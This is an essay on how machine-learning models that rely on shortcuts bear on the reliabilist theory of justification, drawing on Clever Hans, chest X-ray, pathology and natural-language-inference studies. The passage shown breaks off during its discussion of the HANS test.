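# Models that are right for the wrong reasons and the reliabilist theory of justification

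## Background: the horse, the classifier and the theory of justification

Reliabilism is a theory in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. In its best-known form, process reliabilism, a belief is justified when the process that produced it mostly yields true beliefs. Machine-learning engineers apply something close to this standard when they judge a model largely by how often it gives the right answer on test cases. But some models score high because they use a feature that has little to do with the task, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray, and their accuracy falls once that feature no longer coincides with the right answer. People describe such a model as having been right for the wrong reasons. They disagree about whether those who trusted it while its scores were good only needed better tests or needed some insight into how it reached its answers, which reliabilism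 does not require.

The usual illustration of the problem is older than computers and involves a horse.

### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher in Berlin, was showing visitors a horse that seemed to calculate. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his forefoot, and he also appeared to read, know the calendar and name musical notes. He answered strangers even when von Osten was away, which made an ordinary circus trick unlikely. That September thirteen people, including a circus manager and the director of the zoo, watched the horse and signed a report, which Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911) reprints. The report ruled out deliberate signals, and unintentional ones "of the kind which are at present familiar", and called for a serious investigation. Retellings tend to overstate these findings. For example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*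 (2026), a paper on putting the internal states of AI models into words, says the experts apparently verified the horse's performance.

Oskar Pfungst, a Berlin psychologist, conducted the experiments that followed. He mainly compared the horse's answers when the questioner knew the correct answer with its answers when the questioner did not. To test reading, he held up cards with numerals that only the horse could see. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. The two men then told each other their numbers and asked Hans for the same sum again. In other trials, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders and compared its answers when it could see the questioner with its answers when it could not.

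| Test | Correct with the help available | Correct with the help removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals (questioner knows / does not know) | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word (knows / does not know) | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers (knows / does not know) | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Tapping a number (questioner in view / hidden) | 89% of 56 | 6% of 35 |

These figures look decisive, and getting them took some care. The first blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had looked round the edge. Hans answered correctly in 72% of those trials. Von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse saw nothing. Counted that way, they suggested that Hans needed no visual sign. Bystanders could also distort the results. In a calendar test, Hans got 4 of 14 dates right, and it turned out that his keeper was standing by and happened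 to know those four.

The blinders showed that Hans needed to see something, and Pfungst found out what by watching von Osten. When von Osten asked a question, he bent forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Von Osten didn't know he was making these movements, which other successful questioners made too. Carl Stumpf, the psychologist who directed the inquiry, had expected the cue to be some kind of faint whisper, because he did not believe a horse could see movements a circus manager had missed.

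Pfungst then gave the signals on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six similar trials had much the same result. They are the strongest evidence in the series, because the correct answer differed from the one Pfungst's posture signalled, and Hans followed the posture.

Pfungst learned all this from behaviour alone, by changing the conditions and watching the horse and the people around it. Whether the same approach is good enough for machine-learning models is disputed. The comparison between Hans and such models is common in the field. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* compares Hans to an image classifier, described by Lapuschkin and colleagues in 2019, that recognised pictures of horses almost perfectly because many of them carried a copyright tag. In an older story, a system meant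 to detect tanks learned to detect snow or trees instead. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) retells it but warns that its history is shaky, so it is better treated as a parable than as evidence.

### Classifiers, scores and shortcuts

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, for example "wolf" or "dog" to a photograph. In machine learning, an algorithm, rather than a person, finds the rule for assigning labels. It searches a large family of possible rules for one that fits the training data, a set of examples that developers have collected together with their correct labels. A rule can fit the training data very well and still do badly on new cases if it has in effect memorised the examples, so developers hold back a second set of labelled examples, the test data, and use it only to score the finished model. Grote, Genin and Sullivan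 note in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that this forces a trade-off, because each example kept for testing improves the estimate of how good the model is but can't be used to find a better one.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of cases that the model labels correctly. Medical studies often report the AUC ("area under the curve") instead. Many classifiers first give each case a number, then label the case positive if the number passes some threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher number than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. One score can be high when the other is low. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a model that calls everybody healthy is 99% accurate, but its AUC is 0.5. A model with an AUC of 1 can be wrong about nearly everyone if its threshold is too low. An AUC of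 0.954 therefore doesn't imply that a model is right about 95% of the time, though the philosopher Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, interprets the AUC reported for a classifier of faces that way.

The snow rule is an idealised classifier that sorts photographs of wolves and dogs, answering "wolf" exactly when the photograph contains snow. A real experiment with huskies and wolves inspired the example. If the wolves in the data mostly stand on snow and the dogs mostly on grass, the snow rule will do well. The animal's own appearance is the core feature, the one the model was meant to use. Snow is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the available data but stops predicting it under conditions that matter. A husky on snow is a conflict case, since the shortcut points to one answer and the core feature to another. Pfungst's test of Hans that paired the question "3 plus 4" with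 the posture for 14 was also a conflict case.

The snow rule misclassifies all the conflict cases and no others, so its accuracy on any collection of photographs is 1 minus the share of conflict cases. With 300 conflict cases among 10,000 test photographs, it scores 97%. The same rule scores close to zero at a sled-dog kennel in winter, where nearly every picture shows a dog on snow.

The data has changed. A difference between the data developers used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use is called a distribution shift. Shifts are distinct from shortcuts, and Grote and colleagues list them separately. When the virus behind COVID-19 mutated, early symptoms lost much of their predictive value, which would have made even a model that used sensible features less accurate. A shortcut can remain in a model for years without doing harm until a shift breaks its link with the label.

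### What a test score guarantees

It would be a mistake to conclude that test scores mean little. There is a mathematical guarantee behind them, and it is strong.

Let *a* be the model's true accuracy, meaning the probability that it correctly labels a new case drawn at random from some source. Let *â* be its measured accuracy on *n* test cases drawn independently from the same source. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, says that for any margin ε

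P(|*â* − *a*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2*n*ε²).

With 10,000 test cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, 2nε² is 2 × 10,000 × 0.0004 = 8, so the chance that the measured accuracy is off by more than 2 points is at most 2·exp(−8), or about 0.0007. This bound holds for any model, however large or obscure. With only 1,000 cases, the bound is about 0.9, which is almost useless.

The guarantee holds only if the developers settled on the model before looking at the test data. If they try 1,000 candidates on the same 10,000 cases and keep the best, each candidate has a chance of up to 0.0007 of a misleading score, and the bound on the chance that at least one misleads rises to about 0.67. This is why Grote and colleagues say that a test set is good for only one use. The probability also applies to the process of drawing the sample. The cases actually drawn may still be unrepresentative, and the inequality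 implies only that this was unlikely beforehand.

The most important condition here is that the test cases come from the same distribution as the cases in which people will use the model. Hoeffding's inequality applies even to the snow rule. If the rule scores 97% on 10,000 photographs, its accuracy on further photographs from that source is very probably between 95% and 99%. But the inequality doesn't bound the rule's accuracy on photographs from the kennel, and a larger test set from the old source would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of accuracy on that source.

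### Goldman's theory of justification

Modern process reliabilism goes back to the American philosopher Alvin Goldman, who set out in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) to explain what makes a belief justified without using words such as "evidence" or "reason", which already imply justification. He looked at what causes beliefs. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation produce unjustified beliefs and often lead to error, while good reasoning, memory and ordinary perception produce justified beliefs and mostly lead to truth. Goldman proposed that the difference in justification is entirely a difference in reliability. On his theory, a belief is justified if it results from a reliable cognitive process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones.

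Goldman declined to say how reliable a process has to be, arguing that the everyday notion of justification is vague too. He held that it need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. He also left open whether a "tendency" means how often the process actually succeeds or how often it would succeed in other realistic circumstances. These two rates are usually about the same, but they can be very different for a model that uses a shortcut, and much of the later argument depends on this difference.

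Reliabilism doesn't require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Someone who learned a fact from good evidence and has since forgotten the evidence may still believe it with justification. Beddor (2026) points out in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* that on this view justification depends partly on luck, a consequence many philosophers find hard to accept. Two rangers might each receive a wolf detector with the same test report, but one detector responds to the shape of the animal and the other to snow. The rangers have the same information and reason in the same way, yet a reliabilist can say that only one of them ends up with justified beliefs.

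Goldman saw that a reliable process is not enough to justify a belief when the believer has good grounds to distrust that process. In his example, Jones's parents falsely tell him that his memories from the age of seven are not real. Jones has excellent reason to trust his parents, but he goes on believing the memories. Goldman therefore added a condition that the believer must have no other reliable process available that would have led him to give up the belief. Taking account of what one has just learned is such a process. So a ranger who knows that the detector relies on snow, and still believes it when it labels a husky a wolf, is unjustified on Goldman's theory. The difficult case is the ranger who has only the test report.

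Justification also differs from knowledge, since a person can know only what is true but can be justified in believing something false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), epistemologists widely regard justification as necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, even when the belief is true. They have proposed further conditions, including safety and sensitivity, to rule out beliefs that are true by luck.

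Goldman, "with some hesitation", counted only events inside the believer's nervous system as part of the process. But a ranger's belief about a wolf depends mostly on events inside a computer. Computational reliabilism, which Durán has developed with several co-authors, extends the theory to such cases. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) explains that the reliability requirement then applies to the computational process that carries out the task.

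On Durán's view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, meaning one that gives true outputs most of the time. On the rival view, the person is justified only if somebody has shown how the algorithm reached the output and the person has reasons to think that it did reach it that way. Durán adds that people must have built and maintained the algorithm with the help of "reliability indicators", such as formal methods, performance measures and expert judgement. He therefore doesn't accept a high score alone as sufficient, and he denies that the accuracy of the face classifier mentioned above, which sorted people into criminals and non-criminals, could justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal.

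Two positions, simpler than Durán's pair and slightly different from it, make the dispute easier to follow. Pure reliabilism holds that only reliability justifies belief in a model's output. Insight into the model's workings matters only as evidence of how reliable it is. Explanationism holds that justified belief requires some insight into why the output tracks the truth. This mechanistic insight consists of knowing which features the model uses and how, and knowing how those features relate to the thing predicted. If a detector responds to snow, the first part is learning that it does, and the second is knowing that wolves can leave the snow and that huskies can stand on it.

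Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfectly correct description of a perfectly reliable model describes only the model, and that any conclusion about how the world is structured needs premises from elsewhere. They do not draw an explanationist conclusion about prediction, however, because they hold that one may be justified in believing that a reliable model's output is about right without any account of why it is.

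### The challenge to reliabilism

Models that are right for the wrong reasons seem to pose a problem for reliabilism. The argument concerns a user who has seen a model's test scores but doesn't know that it relies on a shortcut.

1. The model is accurate: on a large and properly conducted test it gave the right answer nearly every time.
2. Belief in its outputs therefore counts as justified, if reliabilism is true.
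3. The model uses a shortcut.
4. Belief in the outputs of a model that uses a shortcut is unjustified.
5. So accuracy is not enough for justification, and reliabilism is mistaken.

Reliabilists reject the step from 1 to 2. A model can be accurate on a test without being reliable, because reliability concerns the cases that matter, which may not be the ones in the test. The snow rule was never reliable, so reliabilism does not count belief in its outputs as justified. The test failed to reveal this because it contained too few huskies on snow. A reliabilist can therefore accept premise 4 about the snow rule, but a pure reliabilist will not accept it in general, since a model might use a strange feature that keeps predicting the label wherever anyone has reason to apply the model. Reliabilists who reply this way still have to specify which cases matter, without waiting to see where the model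 fails.

Explanationists accept all four premises. They think premise 2 correctly states what reliabilism implies and premise 4 shows that the implication is false. They also do not think a better test would repair the theory, because a user who knows that the model scored excellently but lacks mechanistic insight into how it did so cannot tell whether it responds to wolves or to snow.

A third view, the knowledge view, accepts the first three premises and denies the fourth. On this view, someone who relies on a model with an excellent record, and has no hint of a problem, has arguably done everything one can ask of a believer, and the belief is justified. But it may still fall short of knowledge. A ranger who correctly believes that there is a wolf in the picture, because there happens to be snow under it, does not know that there is a wolf. The knowledge view therefore agrees that the belief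 is defective, but rejects premise 4's claim that the defect is a lack of justification.

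## Image classifiers that rely on hospital marks, scanners and backgrounds

The argument against reliabilism requires a model that scored well on a proper test while relying on a shortcut. Most documented candidates come from medicine, and the shortcut did much more damage in some than in others. The most famous candidate, a model that sorted huskies from wolves, is a poor example because its builders intended it to be a bad classifier.

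### Huskies and wolves

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a simple classifier to rely on the background, to find out whether people would notice. They chose its 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. When tested on 60 more photographs, it labeled a picture "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

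The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, and the two wrong ones were both for conflict cases, a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces to account for a trained model's output. These explanations showed which parts of each photograph had mattered most to the answer.

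| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but the students were not judging a classifier with an excellent score. It was right eight times out of ten, and both mistakes suggested that it was relying on snow. Nearly half of the students mentioned snow before they saw any explanation. Some of the change may also have come from looking at the photographs a second time, since nobody did that without explanations.

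Retellings of the experiment can omit that the wolf classifier was deliberately trained to rely on snow. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, cite it as an example of "a high performance system" that calls any canine in the snow a wolf. Their own work on chest X-rays is much better evidence that such systems exist.

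### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) carried out the first large study of the problem in X-rays, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a network in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained one neural network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and tested each on images that were not in its training set. The table gives the AUCs.

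| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on the pooled data had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital. The AUC is based on comparing random pairs of one positive and one negative case. In nearly three quarters of such pairs in the pooled data, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the patient without it came from NIH. A network can get all of those pairs right by recognising the hospital. To test how high an AUC this could produce, Zech and colleagues ranked the test images by hospital alone and got 0.861.

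This changes how one should read the Indiana result. The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 was statistically significant, and it is natural to describe it as a network doing worse at a new hospital. But 0.815 is no worse than the network managed inside either of the hospitals it came from. It is more accurate to say that the pooled test had exaggerated its ability all along. (Indiana also had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885.)

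Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, which often differed between hospitals. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because other parts of the image also identified the hospital. The researchers divided the images into 49 regions and found that, in a typical NIH image, about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

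A network's ability to recognise the hospital doesn't prove that the pneumonia detector did so, so the researchers tested this by varying the data. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% while changing how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new images from them and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 on Indiana. With the imbalance reversed, the scores were 0.849 and 0.683. A stronger link between hospital and disease improved the network's scores on the familiar hospitals but never on Indiana. It is less certain that the network got worse on Indiana, because the margins of error there are wide.

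Restricting a model to one hospital may not help either. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays correctly in all 6,254 images. The researchers discovered only afterwards, by looking through the images, that the two departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers. The hospital also stored one kind of image with its light and dark reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

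Some of the gap between hospitals may reflect differences in labelling rather than disease. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted a case as positive when the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other hospitals used. To that extent, recognising the hospital helped a network predict the patient's label rather than whether the patient had pneumonia.

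### COVID-19 and the source of the image

The hospital was a strong clue to the diagnosis in Zech's data and a perfect one in much of the early work on COVID-19. Many researchers trained networks on positive images from one collection and negative images from another, so a network could get every case right by using any systematic difference between the collections.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, revised journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such networks to examine them. They assembled their first dataset in the usual way, taking 408 positive X-rays from an online collection of figures from scientific papers and other web sources, and negative X-rays from the NIH. For comparison, they assembled a second dataset that looked safer, with positive and negative images both from the region of Valencia in Spain.

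The networks trained on the first dataset did well on new images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. The researchers expected the Spanish dataset to contain fewer shortcuts, but networks trained on it also did well on images from the same dataset and badly on images from the first. The Spanish dataset still combined two collections from different periods, with the negative images coming from one hospital and the positive images from several.

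DeGrave and colleagues tested some other possible causes of the drop in performance. Simpler networks, which might have been less prone to pick up accidental patterns, showed the same drop. The task might also have changed, because images in scientific papers probably show obvious disease, whereas many of the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test and perhaps nothing visible in the lungs. So the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, and the drop remained.

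The researchers then looked for the shortcuts. Maps of the image regions that mattered most sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the markers for left and right, the edges of the image or the patient's shoulders. To test the effect of the markers, they swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image. As a control, they made 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. None of these lowered the positive image's score as much, and only about four raised the negative image's score as much. This is a targeted robustness test, which changes or isolates one named feature to see whether the model's predictions depend on it. It gives more direct evidence than a map because it measures the feature's effect on the predictions.

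DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. This is plausible but partly an inference. Half of the performance disappeared in the new data, and some of the rest may have come from shortcuts that work in both datasets. One such shortcut was the patient's position in the image. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex in both datasets, which would help wherever COVID-19 was more common in one sex. The researchers therefore warned that external validation, testing a model on data from places or times not used in its training, can miss a shortcut.

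The networks the team studied were reconstructions. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, other groups had mostly published instructions for making their models rather than the models themselves, so the team built and examined hundreds of variants. The result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of one network, but the study didn't document any particular model failing in a clinic.

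### Ink marks and chest drains

Dermatologists sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before surgery. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested how the ink affected a melanoma detector trained on more than 120,000 images and already approved for sale in Europe. They photographed 130 lesions (23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles) with and without ink, then cropped the photographs to remove the marks.

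| Images | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Harmless moles flagged as melanoma (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Since the lesions were the same each time, the ink almost certainly caused the extra false alarms. With ink, the detector classified 72 of the 130 lesions correctly, fewer than if it had called them all harmless. The AUC barely changed because the ink raised the scores of harmless moles past the threshold, but most of them still scored lower than the melanomas.

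Winkler and colleagues suggested that ink may have been common in the training images of melanomas, which would explain why the network associated ink with melanoma. The network did better on the cropped images than on the images that never had ink, so something else around the moles may also have misled it, or it may work better on close-ups.

The chest-drain case is medically more worrying. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets into the space around the lung, and doctors usually treat it with a tube that drains the air. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network trained on the NIH's public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. He then labelled the test images by hand and found drains in 80% of the collapsed-lung cases. The network's overall AUC was 0.87, but it was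 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

An untreated collapsed lung can kill, but the network was best at detecting the condition in patients who already had a drain. These patients least needed to be identified, since they were already being treated. The overall score obscured this weakness because they were the majority.

The difference in AUC doesn't quite prove that the network relied on drains, because doctors may put drains into the worst cases, which might also be the easiest to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) makes this explanation less likely. It found that a network's confidence that a lung had collapsed was higher when a drain was present, even among patients whose lungs had not collapsed.

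Unlike the hospital marks, this shortcut works at other hospitals, because hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains. A network that looks for drains could therefore keep a good overall score at one new hospital after another, as Zech and colleagues pointed out, and still miss new patients in an emergency department who don't yet have drains. Only a test that separates the patients with drains from those without would expose this failure. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that newer models, which take both images and text, can also have good average scores and still fail badly on particular diagnoses.

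### Knee X-rays and beer

In each of these cases, the network could have used a real sign of disease. In 2024 Hill and colleagues at Dartmouth Health, an American hospital group, took more than 25,000 knee X-rays and trained networks to predict whether the patient drank beer or ate refried beans, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. The X-rays probably contained no real sign of either, but the networks did better than chance. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a paper on the language people use about AI, describes the accuracy for refried beans as moderate. That is a better guide to the result than headlines suggesting that X-rays could reveal what people drink.

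The researchers found that the networks relied on differences between X-ray machines and between clinics, whose patients presumably had different diets. They did not think that beer leaves a trace in the knee. Networks could also learn the year an X-ray was taken, as others have learned to recognise a patient's race. Dartmouth Health called attempts to remove these shortcuts only "marginally successful", because a network that could no longer use one pattern would learn another.

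The case is good evidence that scanners and clinics leave traces that a model can use, even in an image of a knee. It is weaker evidence that accurate models fail, because these models were only moderately accurate, nobody wanted to use them, and predictions based on the clinic might well remain accurate for new patients at the same clinics.

### Pathology models in 2025 and 2026

The experiments on pneumonia, COVID-19, skin lesions, chest drains and knees all predate 2025, and several used small networks. The one Zech and colleagues used had about 7 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Some current models for pathology, the study of diseased tissue, have more than a billion. One might hope that larger models trained on more varied images have learned to ignore signs of which hospital an image came from.

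Most of these pathology models are foundation models. Their developers train them on huge collections of unlabelled tissue images to turn any image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises it. Other people then train small classifiers on the embeddings, for example to recognise a tumour. If the embedding records which hospital stained and scanned the tissue, every classifier built on it can use that information.

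de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 image patches of five cancers from five medical centres. A simple classifier working from the embeddings of one model, Phikon-v2, named the right centre 99% of the time and the right cancer 83% of the time. To compare the models, the researchers looked at the 50 nearest neighbours of each image, meaning the images with the most similar embeddings, and divided the number that showed the same cancer by the number that came from the same centre. A ratio below 1 means that the centre influenced similarity more than the cancer did. Nine of the ten models fell below 1. The exception, Virchow2, scored 1.2.

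When a nearest-neighbour classifier got the cancer wrong, they also checked which hospital the misleading neighbours came from. If the hospital made no difference, one in five would have come from the same hospital as the image being classified. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. So the information the models stored about the hospital was contributing to mistakes.

A more recent paper, *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026), compares 20 models. The researchers could recover an image's hospital from every model, with an accuracy between 91% and 100% averaged over the hospitals. Almost all of the models also made it easy to tell tumour from normal tissue, but they differed in whether hospital or tissue type had more influence when the two conflicted. For each image, the researchers compared its distance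 from images of the same kind of tissue at another hospital with its distance from images of the other kind of tissue at its own hospital. In the best model on this measure, GenBio-PathFM, 9% of the images were closer to the other kind of tissue at their own hospital, and in the worst, Hibou-L, 99% were. Classifiers built on models that did better on this measure tended to lose less accuracy when a shortcut was available. The results were milder on two other collections of images, where the typical image was closer to its own kind of tissue in nearly all of the models, though every model still had some images that were closer to the other kind from the same hospital.

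These figures give little support to the idea that making models larger solves the problem. Hibou-L did worse than its smaller sister model. A network trained on ordinary photographs, which Grisi and colleagues included for comparison, had a better typical result than 11 of the 20 pathology models, although it was also less good at recognising tumours. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, looked at size directly, testing models on realistically distorted images and on images deliberately unlike the training images. The twelve foundation models mostly coped better than older networks, but the benefit levelled off somewhere between 300 and 600 million parameters, and the billion-parameter models did no better. The second test is only indirect evidence about reliance on the hospital, because the unlike images could differ from the training images in any respect.

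A model's robustness to differences between hospitals may depend more on the amount of training data than on the number of parameters. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an analysis of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues in which models trained on more data tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.69. That correlation is fairly strong, but the models also differed in many other ways.

Targeted retraining seems to work better than making models larger. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) examined images of the same slides taken on several scanners, so only the machine differed. The embeddings mostly grouped the images by scanner. An added training step made predictions more consistent across scanners and slightly more accurate. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further training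 of this kind improved every model tested on a standard benchmark of robustness to differences between hospitals. Scores tended towards 0.9, where 1 would mean full robustness, and the models lost little of their ability to tell tissues apart.

The problem has become smaller in the best models but has not disappeared, and developers now measure it. Most of these measurements use small patches of tissue. *HERO* (2026), which presents another pathology model, points out that nobody has yet properly measured robustness on whole slides, across several institutions, for the predictions doctors care about, such as a patient's prognosis.

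Recent evidence of this kind is scarcer for X-rays. *RoentMod* describes a method that edits signs of one disease into a healthy person's chest X-ray. Existing models then gave higher scores to other diseases too. This might be a shortcut, but some lung diseases occur together, so a doctor who saw one might reasonably suspect another. *Mask of Truth* covered parts of medical images and found strong evidence that networks for chest X-rays could rely on irrelevant regions. It found no sign of a shortcut in the scores for eye photographs, but the researchers cautioned that a network can use the right region and still rely on the wrong feature in it.

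### How far accuracy fell

These studies measured how much worse the models performed when conditions changed, and the size of the drop varied widely. None of them followed a model in everyday clinical use and counted the patients it harmed.

Accuracy collapsed in the COVID-19 networks, which lost half of their performance on images from elsewhere, and in the pneumonia networks that Zech and colleagues trained on artificially unbalanced data. The melanoma detector's accuracy also collapsed if measured by correct diagnoses, though its AUC fell only mildly. These are the models that a reliabilist can most easily say were never reliable.

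In other cases accuracy fell by less. The ordinary pneumonia networks lost 0.05 to 0.09 of AUC when moved between NIH and Mount Sinai, and the better pathology models lost about 0.07 on unfamiliar images. The chest-drain network scored 0.10 lower on patients without drains than it did overall. That drop is not huge, but it affects the patients most at risk. Whether such a model still counts as reliable depends on which patients one includes and on how much reliability justification requires, which Goldman left vague.

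In the remaining cases, nobody has shown a failure in use. These include the beer and refried-bean networks and many pathology models, where a record of the hospital in an embedding does no harm until a classifier uses it and the link between hospital and disease changes. The husky classifier failed as its makers intended. Shortcuts that keep working in new places, such as a patient's sex in the COVID-19 data, are the most awkward for both reliabilists and explanationists. A model that used one might pass every external test, so a pure reliabilist has no obvious ground for complaint, and an explanationist has to say what is wrong with a model that keeps being right.

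## Language and multimodal models that exploit patterns in their tests

Shortcuts in language tasks often come from the people who wrote the questions, whereas in most of the image cases they came from the hospital or machine that produced the picture. Writers tend to keep their habits from one test to the next, so a model that has learned those habits can keep doing well on questions it has never seen.

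### Answering from half of the question

Natural language inference is the task of judging whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is labeled "entailment" because it follows from the premise. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is labeled "contradiction" because it conflicts with the premise, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is labeled "neutral" because it might be true or false. Someone who sees only the hypothesis should not be able to tell which label is right.

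For SNLI and MultiNLI, two large collections of such pairs, paid online workers read premises and wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67% of the SNLI test pairs, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 54%, compared with 35%.

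The workers were probably saving effort. They could easily contradict a caption by adding "nobody" or "no", or by mentioning a cat, since so many of the SNLI captions described dogs. To write a sentence that followed from the caption, they could simply replace "dog" with "animal". The example about the two dogs comes from the workers' instructions, and "outdoors" and "animal" were among the words that best predicted entailment.

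MultiNLI has a second test set, with kinds of text that are absent from the training data. The classifier scored 52% on it, almost as high as on the familiar kinds. So the shortcut still worked in something close to external validation, presumably because the workers wrote all the hypotheses under similar instructions.

A shortcut can exist without better models using it, so Gururangan and colleagues tested three strong models that saw both sentences. They scored each model separately on the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and the pairs it had got wrong. The best of the three scored 93% on the first group and 73% on the second. The gap suggests that it did use the shortcut, although some pairs in the second group may be harder for other reasons. A model that ignored the premise would score far below 73% on the second group, so this one didn't rely on the shortcut alone.

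Later models may have relied on this shortcut less. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports that when the premise was missing, the newer language models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet did no better than always guessing the most common label, while an older network scored 45%. But the newer models might have learned to use the shortcut only when a premise was present, which a test without premises would not detect.

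### Word overlap and the HANS test

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) examined the shortcut of answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. When this rule applies in the MultiNLI training data, it is right about 89% of the time (2,158 pairs fit it and 261 contradict it). They wrote a new test set, HANS, with 30,000 pairs, half of them designed so that the rule fails.

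One of these pairs has the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor." Every word of the hypothesis is in the premise, so the shortcut gives "entailment". But the actor pays in the premise and the doctor pays in the hypothesis, so the premise does not imply the hypothesis, which makes this a conflict case. If the hypothesis were "The actor paid the doctor", the words would still overlap, but "entailment" would be correct.

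A model that used the grammar would get both kinds of pair right, while one that used only the overlap would get all of the first kind wrong and all of the second kind right. HANS contains 1,000 pairs of each kind, and BERT scored 0% on the first and 100% on the second.

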